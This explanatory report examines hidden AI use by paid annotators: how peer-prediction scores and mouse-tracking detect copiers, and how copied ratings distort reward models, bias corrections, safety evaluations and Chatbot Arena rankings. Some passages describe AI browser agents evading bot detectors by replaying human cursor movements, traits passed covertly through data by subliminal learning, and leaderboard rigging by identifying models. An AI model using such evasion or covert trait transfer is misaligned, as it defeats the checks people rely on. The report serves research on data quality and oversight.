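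Filters based on agreement, like NVIDIA's, have the weakness described earlier, since annotators who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores annotators by the statistical relation between their answers, so it doesn't require a set of correct answers. The simplest version counts how often two annotators agree, which can reward laziness. Suppose that 5% of comments are toxic and honest annotators label 90% of comments correctly. Two honest annotators agree on 82% of comments, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Someone who labels everything "not toxic" without reading it agrees with an honest annotator 86% of the time, and so gets a higher score.

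A method called correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions. The lazy annotator also agrees 86% of the time when the company compares her answer about one comment with someone else's answer about another, so her score is zero. Two honest annotators agree about 76% of the time across different comments, so their score is 0.06.

Copying from an AI defeats this version because the AI's answers vary with the question. Suppose an AI picks A on half of all pairs and B on the other half. People favour its choice on 70% of the pairs, and honest annotators report the true favourite 90% of the time. Any two annotators' answers to different pairs then agree half the time, so their score is their agreement rate on shared pairs minus 0.50. Two honest annotators agree on 82% of shared pairs and score 0.32. Two copiers agree on all of them and score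 0.50. A copier and an honest annotator agree on 66% and score 0.16. Once about a third of the annotators copy, a copier has a higher average score than an honest annotator.

### Subtracting what the AI would have said

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends correlated agreement to deal with copying. The buyer of the ratings has an AI rate the same pairs, which costs little, and then compares annotators only within groups of pairs that received the same AI rating.

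For each pair that annotator i rated, the method picks another annotator, j, who also rated it, and adds one point if they agree. It then picks a different pair that j rated, with the same Z, and subtracts a point if i's answer to the first pair agrees with j's answer to the second. Averaged over many draws, i's score is

sᵢ = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(agree on the same pair | Z = k) − P(agree across different pairs | Z = k)]

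where k runs through the AI's possible answers. With two options, agreeing means giving the same answer. On a longer scale, two answers h and l count as agreeing if annotators give them to the same pair more often than chance would predict:

P(h, l | Z = k) > P(h | Z = k) × P(l | Z = k)

"A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might therefore count as agreement.

In the example above, take only the pairs where the AI says A. People truly favour A on 70% of them. An honest annotator says A on

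0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

of these pairs. Two honest annotators still agree on 82% of shared pairs. Across different pairs, they agree when both happen to say A or both happen to say B:

0.66² + 0.34² = 55%

On pairs where the AI says A, two honest annotators agree 82% of the time on the same pair and 55% of the time across different pairs, so they score 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. A copier always says A, so she agrees with an honest annotator 66% of the time in both cases and scores 0. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they also score 0. The results are the same on pairs where the AI says B, so copying no longer earns anything, however many people do it.

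### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, annotators recruited through Prolific compared two AI answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale. The second dataset has 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Each annotator rated about 180 comparisons.

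Nobody knows who cheated in these datasets, so the researchers treated the original annotators as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the annotators copied an AI on every question, up to 20% answered at random with each answer as frequent as in the whole dataset, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten. The copied answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or one of three small open models, and the buyer's Z came from a separate run of the same model.

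The researchers compared their conditioned score with four alternatives. Two were simple agreement and correlated agreement. Another counted agreement only when it differed from the AI's answer. The last, the EM algorithm, estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rates together, going back and forth until the estimates settle. The table shows the results on the preference data. Each figure is an AUROC, here the probability that a random original annotator scores higher than a random cheater:

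| AI that copiers used | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement against the AI | EM | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The older EM algorithm did as well as the conditioned score, or better, against every model except GPT-4. The weaker models' ratings often differed from people's, so their copiers stood out as bad annotators. GPT-4's ratings were more closely related to people's ratings than two experts' ratings were to each other, so its copiers looked like excellent annotators until the researchers accounted for GPT-4's ratings. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, EM's AUROC against GPT-4 copiers was 0.41 or lower,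 which is worse than guessing, while the conditioned score's was 0.77 or lower. All five models are now old, and the GPT-4 results are probably the best guide to current models.

On the three toxicity questions, the conditioned score was best or joint best in 13 of the 15 combinations of question and model, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94. In all but one combination, the score beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the buyer had AI ratings for only half of the questions.

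An AUROC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff that wrongly rejects 5% of honest annotators would catch only about 43% of cheaters. True performance may be somewhat better, because some of the original annotators may have cheated. Others may have had unusually difficult questions. Collecting more ratings from each annotator would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't remove real differences between honest people.

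### Which assumptions held

The paper's strongest guarantee is that no form of cheating can raise an annotator's score by more than a small amount. It requires that, once the buyer knows Z, a copier's AI answer gives almost no further information about the right answer or about another copier's answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this condition and found that it generally fails, even when all the answers come from the same model.

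Chatbots' answers vary from run to run, which explains part of this. GPT-4 might choose A every time on one pair and six times out of ten on another. The buyer can't tell from a single answer of A how often GPT-4 would choose A on that pair, but two copiers' answers will both depend on it. Running the model several times on each pair would probably reduce this problem.

A weaker assumption is enough when annotators judge some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest, as long as the question doesn't affect which they do. The assumption is that two honest annotators have more in common, after allowing for Z, than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest annotator do. This held in nearly every test where the buyer used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers scored 0.26 on the paper's measure of the remaining relation and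 two people scored 0.23. With the other four models, two people scored higher than two copiers, but only by about 0.04 to 0.05.

The method could still detect GPT-4 copiers in the simulations, probably because they made up at most a fifth of the crowd, so it compared them mostly with real people. On a platform where most workers copy, it would compare copiers mostly with each other, and they might outscore the honest minority.

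### Part-time copying and unknown models

An annotator who copies some of her ratings is harder to identify than one who copies all of them. In the worked example, copying the ratings for a random half of the pairs cuts a skilled annotator's score from 0.27 to 0.13. But an annotator who never copies and reports the true favourite only 70% of the time also scores 0.13 when compared with the same honest colleagues, so the company can't tell the two apart by score.

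She could also copy the AI only some of the time. If she follows it by default and overrules it on half of the pairs where it is wrong, she scores 0.17, more than the mediocre annotator, although the AI made most of her choices. She saves effort if she overrules only obvious mistakes. More elaborate mixtures of her own judgement and the AI's answers can even score higher than honest reporting. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two annotators each answer 0 only if both their own judgement and the AI's answer are 0. With one choice of numbers, this raises their score from 0.28 to 0.32, though it saves no effort.

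The buyer also has to guess which AI the copiers use. If the buyer's Z comes from an old model and an annotator copies a newer, better one, her answers will contain information that Z doesn't. If the newer model picks people's true favourite 80% of the time, whatever the old model picks, then copying it earns a score of 0.20 in the worked example, the same as an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time.

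To address this, the researchers calculate each annotator's score once for every model that copiers might use and keep the lowest. A copier should do badly on at least one calculation, while an honest annotator should do reasonably well on all of them. This worked when the simulated copiers chose between two models and the buyer had both. It offers much less protection against a model that isn't on the buyer's list, or one that an annotator has told to judge by unusual criteria. Older methods such as EM could pick out copiers if each used a different model, because their answers would be less alike, but many annotators probably use the same few popular chatbots.

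### What the score certifies

A high score is evidence that an annotator's ratings contain information that the buyer's AI didn't supply, but not that she is human, since a different AI could also supply such information. A low score isn't evidence of cheating, because an honest annotator who reads every answer carefully and always reaches the same verdict as the AI will score 0, just like someone who copies the AI's ratings. On factual questions where the AI is nearly always right, all good annotators will score close to 0.

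This is the right thing to measure for some buyers. A developer gains little from paying a person for a rating that an AI would have given for far less money, even if the person worked hard on it. But a developer that wants an independent check on its AI gains from honest agreement, and a company that withheld pay for low scores would punish the raters who provided it.

The method also favours conventional opinions. It assumes that annotators are broadly alike, so someone whose honest preferences differ from her colleagues' will score lower. If most annotators share a mistake that the AI doesn't make, such as preferring confident answers, those who make it will score higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger on tasks where AI is much better than people, and limit their method to subjective questions and to tasks where human experts set the standard.

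How much an annotator loses by copying also depends on how the company turns scores into pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees assume pay proportional to the score, while many employers prefer a bonus for passing a cutoff. If the annotator in the worked example copied half the pairs, she would lose half her bonus under proportional pay but would expect to keep all of it with a cutoff of 0.10.

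*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for rankings that also works for people who dislike risk. The method rewards agreement measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of items that two people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Annotators who copied their rankings from the same chatbot would presumably score well, so a company would still need a way to account for the chatbot's answers.

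The conditioned score can be adapted to written judgements. In a preliminary test on reviews of 500 conference papers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each review to 19 judgements, such as whether the reviewer praised or criticised the experiments. They then removed what each review shared with an AI-written one before comparing reviewers. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. Because the test uses a reviewer's judgements rather than her wording, it should be fairer than a detector to someone who used a chatbot only to improve her English.

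### Response times and mouse movements

Timing annotators can reveal ratings made too quickly to be careful. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent an average of 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Someone who spends ten seconds on such a pair hasn't read it. But someone copying a rating can wait before clicking, so a plausible time is very weak evidence of honest work.

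The pattern of times might be more informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a well-established finding from psychology that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. In the standard explanation, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by enough, which happens sooner when one option is much better. An honest annotator should therefore be quicker on pairs where one response is much better than the other. A copier's time would depend more on how long it takes to copy the text into a chatbot and get its reply.

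Evidence from real preference data is discouraging for this kind of test. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times to estimate the strength of preferences in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. The times didn't help, even when the researchers compared each annotator only with herself. Agreement between annotators worked much better. The times probably failed because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to the decision. Tasks that require only a click might give clearer results. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, though recording them would take little effort.

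Counting clicks and window switches doesn't help much either. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users clicked an average of 72 times and everyone else 69. Suspected AI users did switch windows more often, but a rule based on frequent switching missed many of them and flagged many other people. The rule would be even less useful for annotators who are allowed to search the web.

Mouse movements are much better evidence when an AI agent operates the browser. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. They trained four detectors only to separate people from ordinary bots, and three of these classified 30% to 39% of the Claude sessions as human. When they added AI agents as a third category, their detectors caught every agent session, including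 524 in which the agent replayed real people's cursor movements. Two measurements were enough: how often the mouse produced events, and how often a click occurred without the pointer first moving to that spot.

The test was easier than real screening would be, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the Claude data came from other tasks. The detectors also picked up traces of the automation tool rather than of an AI's judgement. An agent that controlled the mouse differently might leave no such traces. An annotator who reads a chatbot's verdict on her phone and clicks it herself would produce ordinary human mouse movements.

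## What hidden AI feedback does to model training

Some copied ratings will get past every check described so far, and a developer will train on them. They can do more damage than the same number of careless ratings, because careless mistakes mostly cancel out, while an AI's mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

### How copying can reverse a preference

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for them, r(A) and r(B):

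P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))])

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the ratings favours A, and the model fits them exactly, the result is

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Suppose that people favour A 40% of the time, so B should score higher. Then 30% of the raters stop doing the work. They either click at random or copy an AI that favours A 90% of the time:

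| Raters | Share of ratings for A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 40% | −0.41 |
| 30% click at random | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43% | −0.28 |
| 30% copy the AI | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55% | +0.20 |

Random clicking pulls the share towards 50%, so it weakens the preference but can't reverse it. Copying reverses the preference once more than 20% of the raters do it, and the chatbot in training then learns to write answers like A. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance in both cases, but when copying is above 20%, it also makes the developer more certain of the wrong order.

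The threshold is this low because people were almost evenly divided. If only 10% of them favoured A, half the raters would have to copy the AI before the order changed. When the AI agrees with the majority, copying exaggerates the majority's preference. If people favour A 60% of the time and 30% of raters copy the same AI, the data show 69%, and the gap between the scores nearly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.80.

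Developers rarely collect enough ratings of one pair to measure such shares. A reward model instead learns from features that many pairs have in common. If the AI favours longer answers, the copied ratings all push the reward model towards scoring longer answers higher. Random clicks are unrelated to any feature of the answers. The usual theory of reward modelling, as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats each rating as a random draw from the whole population's preferences, but a copied rating is drawn from a chatbot's.

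### Five raters who make the same mistakes

Developers often collect several ratings of each pair so that individual errors average out. This works less well if the raters make the same errors. If the errors of n raters all have the same spread, and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

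Five raters whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent raters. Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

Honest raters are much more varied. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students judging each pair. The two made the same choice (A, B or neither) on only 59% of the pairs. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. The researchers also inferred the preferences of several open language models by checking which answer was more predictable to each model. Most of the model pairs they compared had a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters,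 and some pairs were two versions of the same model, so current chatbots from different companies may agree less.

A developer could easily mistake this uniformity for quality. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation and interviewed ten researchers. They found that annotation teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption. If copying spreads, agreement may rise as the data get worse. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that most major papers on human feedback don't report agreement in their methods, so outsiders often couldn't notice the rise.

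### Which way AI raters lean

The damage from copying depends on how the AI's preferences differ from people's. They often differ on length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four AI raters favoured longer answers, while the fourth, from Skywork, did not. It also warns that a rater's overall accuracy in matching human choices may not reveal its peculiarities.

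Formatting is another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed two people 30 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown, the code that produces headings and bullet points. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of five AI raters chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the largest gaps are too big to be explained by who took part.

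AI raters also tend to favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this in recent models that judge images as well as text, along with a preference for long answers in some models and for answers in a particular position in others. AI raters may also favour models that behave similarly to them, according to evidence cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). If a company's annotators copy their ratings from a competitor's chatbot, the company may therefore be training its own model to sound like the competitor's. But a model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to distinguish from bias.

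Fake references and rich formatting sway human raters as well as AI ones, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Removing every copied rating would therefore still leave a reward model with biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which include reward models, on pairs built to expose such biases. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations, though the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary pairs. The paper also examines how biases in the training data contribute to this disagreement.

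There is less evidence on whether AI raters represent a narrower range of views. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 127 researchers described how AI answers affect crowdsourced data. Twenty-four said the answers were more uniform, and 16 said they reflected people's diversity less well, though these were impressions rather than measurements. The arithmetic above does imply one source of narrowness. If people are split 60 to 40 and an AI gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, ratings copied from the AI make the minority look smaller than it is.

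### An experiment with known contamination

The closest test of what copied ratings do to a finished model comes from Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They trained models on a mixture of 20% clean ratings and 80% ratings from an AI with a built-in bias, and compared them with models trained only on clean ratings. The training used the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model's output beat a fixed alternative, such as a reference summary:

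| Task | Bias built into the AI rater | Before training on ratings | Mixed ratings | Clean ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews positively | Favours the first answer | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| Summarising posts | Favours longer summaries | 50% | 72% | 82% |
| Dialogue | Favours text it finds probable | 51% | 57% | 64% |

Even heavily contaminated data improved the models, but less than clean data did. It produced about 70% of the improvement from clean data on summaries and about 45% on dialogue.

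These results are only a rough guide to real annotation. No people rated anything. Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the clean ratings on two of the tasks, a sentiment classifier provided them on the film reviews, and the same systems judged the results. When a model that had no role in training judged the summaries, the gap between mixed and clean ratings fell from ten points to five. The biased raters were also weak, agreeing with the clean ratings only 63% to 67% of the time, and a current chatbot would probably do better. But real contamination might be harder to handle, since Xia and colleagues knew exactly which ratings were biased.

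### Demonstrations and the loss of variety

A demonstration pasted from an AI passes on more of that AI's traits than a copied rating does, because the new model is trained to reproduce the demonstration's words. Velutharambath and colleagues review research showing that AI text has a less varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than human text, and that AI help makes different people's writing more alike. Even light editing by an AI can change a text's meaning and voice. A developer who buys demonstrations from 500 people to get a range of answers may therefore get much less variety than those people would produce on their own.

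If developers repeatedly train new models on the output of old ones, the loss can build up. Suppose 1% of human answers contain a dry joke, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the next model learns only from 100 of its answers, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains a joke. In that case the next model has no jokes to learn from, and later models are unlikely to recover them. Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse in a 2024 paper. They trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first and the text eventually became nonsense.

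In their experiment, the researchers mostly replaced the human data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. When they kept a tenth of the original data, the damage was much smaller. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that models don't collapse if each generation's AI text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. In the example, the original human answers would keep reintroducing the joke.

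These replies make it unlikely that pasted demonstrations alone would cause a collapse. Developers still have enormous amounts of text from before ChatGPT, and one contaminated batch is only one step in the series. But the remedy requires text that people wrote, and old text can't supply new kinds of demonstration, such as how to supervise an AI agent. If a third of the people paid to write those use a chatbot, the developer has less human text than it thinks.

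### Traits that leave no visible trace

Long answers and cheerful prose are easy to see, so a developer can look for them. Cloud and colleagues described a less visible effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, which never mentioned owls. After they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). A teacher they had trained to behave badly in a broad range of situations also passed on that behaviour through numbers.

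Cloud and colleagues concluded that the two models must start from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that, in a given model, making "owl" more probable also makes certain unrelated numbers more probable. Training a student on those numbers would then make "owl" more probable too, but only if the student's internal connections resemble the teacher's. Later work has found weak transfer between different base models.

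Gisler and colleagues tested something closer to what annotators do. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase ordinary sentences. They used strict filters to remove any paraphrase that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal, and trained another copy of the model on the rest. The copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and its preference for eagles by 11, but the effects for three other animals were small or uncertain. The effect for dolphins was almost as large when every sentence insulted dolphins. If this happens outside the laboratory, an annotator who has a chatbot reword her own demonstration could pass on some of the chatbot's traits, even though every idea was hers.

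Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning happens in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when they changed the general instructions that the student saw before each question. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed the result for full training on a dataset of about 26,000 number lists from a teacher told to love cats. A student whose weights were all trained named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest add-on named them 87% of the time. But they also found that full training can pass on the trait with far more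 data, so the effect isn't only a product of LoRA.

The traits that pass most easily are also simple. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method clearly passed on a preference in only one of four models and failed to pass on more complex views such as "AI is superior to humans".

Ratings can carry such traits too, though the effects so far are small. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers, then had a copy that was told to love cats choose between them. Training on these choices made the neutral model somewhat fonder of cats, and reversing the choices made it less fond. The researchers calculated the choices from the model's internal probabilities, which an annotator using a chatbot couldn't see. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used an AI's scores as the reward in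 reinforcement learning and showed that traits transferred in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts rarely changed the model's answers, and the researchers detected no shift when the scores came from a different family of models.

The need for a shared starting point limits the risk from hidden feedback but doesn't remove it. Models would most plausibly share one when a company's annotators use that company's own chatbot. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes a method that selects comparisons from an existing preference dataset to instil a trait, and its effects carry over even to different models. But someone has to choose those comparisons deliberately, which a hurried annotator doesn't do. For most developers, the visible habits of the chatbots their annotators use are a larger concern than hidden traits, because any model can learn those habits.

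### The case for open AI feedback

Developers use a lot of AI feedback, and it can work well. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant with AI ratings of harmlessness and human ratings of helpfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). In a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI ratings and models trained on human ratings, for summaries or helpful dialogue. The model trained on AI ratings did better on harmlessness, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that AI feedback worked even when the rater and the model in training had the same starting point.

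*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes these results to consistency. AI raters don't get tired, and they disagree with each other less than crowd workers do. Human ratings have a lot of random error and are usually described as having little bias, while AI ratings have little random error and a lot of bias.

Whether human or AI ratings are better depends partly on how many ratings the developer can afford. Suppose that 40% of people favour A, and that an AI always puts the figure at 50%. The AI's estimate is wrong by 10 points however often the developer asks. An estimate from n people has a typical error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), which is 10 points when n is 24. With fewer than 24 people, the AI's estimate is typically more accurate, and most preference datasets have far fewer ratings per pair. The comparison favours the AI less when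 a reward model can combine evidence from thousands of similar pairs.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks and human feedback for values and subjective questions. Many developers therefore combine the two, and how they do so makes a large difference.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o rate a whole dataset and trained a reward model on the result. They then looked for pairs where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's rating or barely agreed with it, since GPT-4o was probably wrong about many of those. They replaced its ratings of some of these pairs with human ones, trained the reward model again, and repeated the process. With human ratings for only 6% of the pairs, accuracy against the human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then trained chatbots on each version of the data and measured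 how often their answers beat those of the model they had started from:

| Source of ratings | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% random human ratings | 52.5% |
| People only | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% targeted human ratings | 58.1% |

An AI judged these contests, and this may have favoured the AI-assisted versions. On a second dataset of summaries, GPT-4o's ratings alone did nearly as well as people's (59.2% against 60.2%), and the targeted mixture again did best.

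*Skywork-Reward-V2* found that having AI models filter a preference dataset improved a reward model by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people did it. People did much better with help, improving the reward model by 3.2 points when they had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and chatbots, compared with 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. They were not allowed to rely fully on a chatbot and remained responsible for the final judgement.

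A developer can also correct for an AI's bias. Xia and colleagues had the AI rate pairs that already had clean ratings, and measured how much the difference changed the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

corrected loss = loss on AI-rated pairs − average of (loss with AI rating − loss with clean rating)

They also adjusted for differences between the two sets of pairs. On summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 72% to 75%, still well below the 82% for clean ratings. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports better results for image generators, where corrected AI ratings were competitive with full human supervision and needed far fewer human ratings.

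### What changes when the feedback is hidden

Part of this case also applies to hidden feedback. A reward model learns the same thing from a rating however the dataset labels its source. If a chatbot judges a coding answer more accurately than a tired annotator would, the model may improve when she copies the chatbot's rating. Today's chatbots are also much stronger than the AI raters in most of these comparisons. On tasks with checkable answers, the main harm may be that the developer overpaid for the ratings.

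However, the good results came from AI raters that a developer had chosen and instructed. Skywork combined the verdicts of several models and randomised the order of the answers, which reduces the effects of answer order and of any one model's bias. Bai and colleagues' AI raters followed written principles. An annotator who secretly uses AI is more likely to paste both answers into whichever chatbot she has, in the order they appear, and ask which is better. On a question of values, the developer then gets the default opinion of another company's model, possibly a free version that the company replaces a month later.

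Hidden AI feedback also weakens corrections for AI bias without the developer noticing. The formula from Xia and colleagues treats the difference between AI and clean ratings as the bias. If annotators copied 30% of the supposedly clean ratings from the same AI, those pairs would show no difference on average, so the developer would measure only 70% of the bias and leave the rest in the model. If they copied from a different AI, the correction would pull the model partly towards that AI's preferences.

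Targeted human feedback is even more vulnerable to hidden AI use, because it sends people the pairs that an AI finds hard. Those pairs are often hard for people too, so annotators may be most tempted to use a chatbot on them. If they copy GPT-4o's answer, they return the mistake the developer paid them to fix. Xu and colleagues also repeated each human rating in the training data, four times in some experiments, so that the AI's ratings wouldn't swamp the corrections. A copied mistake would get the same extra weight.

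Each human rating matters more when human ratings make up a smaller share of the data. Skywork's method gave the AI raters similar pairs with human ratings as examples before they judged a new pair. If an annotator had copied one of those ratings from an AI, it could influence the AI raters' verdicts on many other pairs, and the dataset would record those verdicts as guided by a person.

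## What hidden AI input does to evaluations and human oversight

A developer who has trained a model on ratings copied from a chatbot can still discover the damage by testing the model against people's judgements. But if those people also used a chatbot, their judgements may contain the same errors as the training data, and the model will pass.

### Comparison groups that secretly use AI

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers usually give it to one group and forbid it to another. If some of the second group use it anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks. Suppose that people solve 40% of a set of laboratory problems alone and 70% with a chatbot. If 30% of the no-AI group secretly use a chatbot, the group solves

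0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%

The chatbot then seems to add 21 points instead of 30. If AI helps everyone equally, the general rule is

measured difference = true effect × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the other group using AI)

Developers use such studies to judge whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, and the error makes the model look safer than it is. It also distorts direct comparisons between AI and people. A model that solves 45% of the problems does better than unaided people, but comparing it with this group would make it look worse than them.

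A researcher who knew that 30% of the group had cheated could divide 21 by 0.7 and recover the true 30 points. If only 10% admit it, the same correction using that figure gives about 23. Some researchers therefore watch for cheating. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers recorded their screens while working on tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. A recording would show a chatbot used on that screen, but not one used on a phone.

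In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of the ICML conference's papers and reviewers either to its total ban on language models or to its policy allowing limited help, and measured AI use in both groups. The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

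This is good evidence about the effect of a ban, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a language model. The detector Pangram found a smaller difference, classifying 37.0% of reviews under the permissive policy and 52.2% under the ban as human-written. If AI use alone explains the extra length, using AI makes a review 8% to 10% longer based on the survey's 69-point gap, or 36% to 46% longer based on the detector's 15-point gap. Neither estimate is reliable, because the survey covered only people who chose to answer and the detector measures only AI's influence on the wording.

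### AI judges that agree with copied labels

Developers often have an AI judge score a model's answers and trust the judge because its scores agree with human labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects that the human labels may not be valid either. Annotators for SummEval, a standard collection of summaries, rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later papers had AI judges use different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. Agreement between such scores doesn't show that the annotators and the AI judges were rating the same thing.

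Hidden AI use makes the comparison partly circular. Suppose that judge X agrees with honest annotators on 75% of pairs and judge Y agrees with them on 80%, so Y is better. The two judges agree with each other on 70%. Now suppose that annotators copied 30% of the labels from X:

| | Agreement with honest labels | Agreement when 30% of labels come from X |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 75% | 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 100% = 82.5% |
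| Judge Y | 80% | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% = 77% |

The developer would choose X, the worse judge, and overestimate its accuracy. This choice could be a serious mistake in safety testing. If X fails to flag a certain kind of dangerous answer, the copied labels will contain the same errors, and the test will count those errors as correct judgments.

A developer can test for this by having people label a random sample under supervision. With 400 supervised labels, X's measured agreement would typically be within about four points of the true 75%, close enough to show that 82.5% was too high. If agreement is the same on the supervised and unsupervised labels, the developer has some reason to trust the unsupervised ones.

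### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Visitors see two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them, and vote for the better one. Voting is unpaid, so ordinary visitors have little reason to let a chatbot choose for them. The greater danger is that someone who wants a particular model to win will use software to vote.

When models are close, a small number of votes can change their order. Suppose one model has won 5,000 of 10,000 contests and the model above it has won 5,100 of 10,000. Just over 200 fake wins would put the lower model ahead. An attacker has to know when that model is on the screen, and the site hides the models' names. But in 2025 Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena,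 roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Min and colleagues found the same year that a few hundred could be enough, because votes between other models also affect a model's rank.

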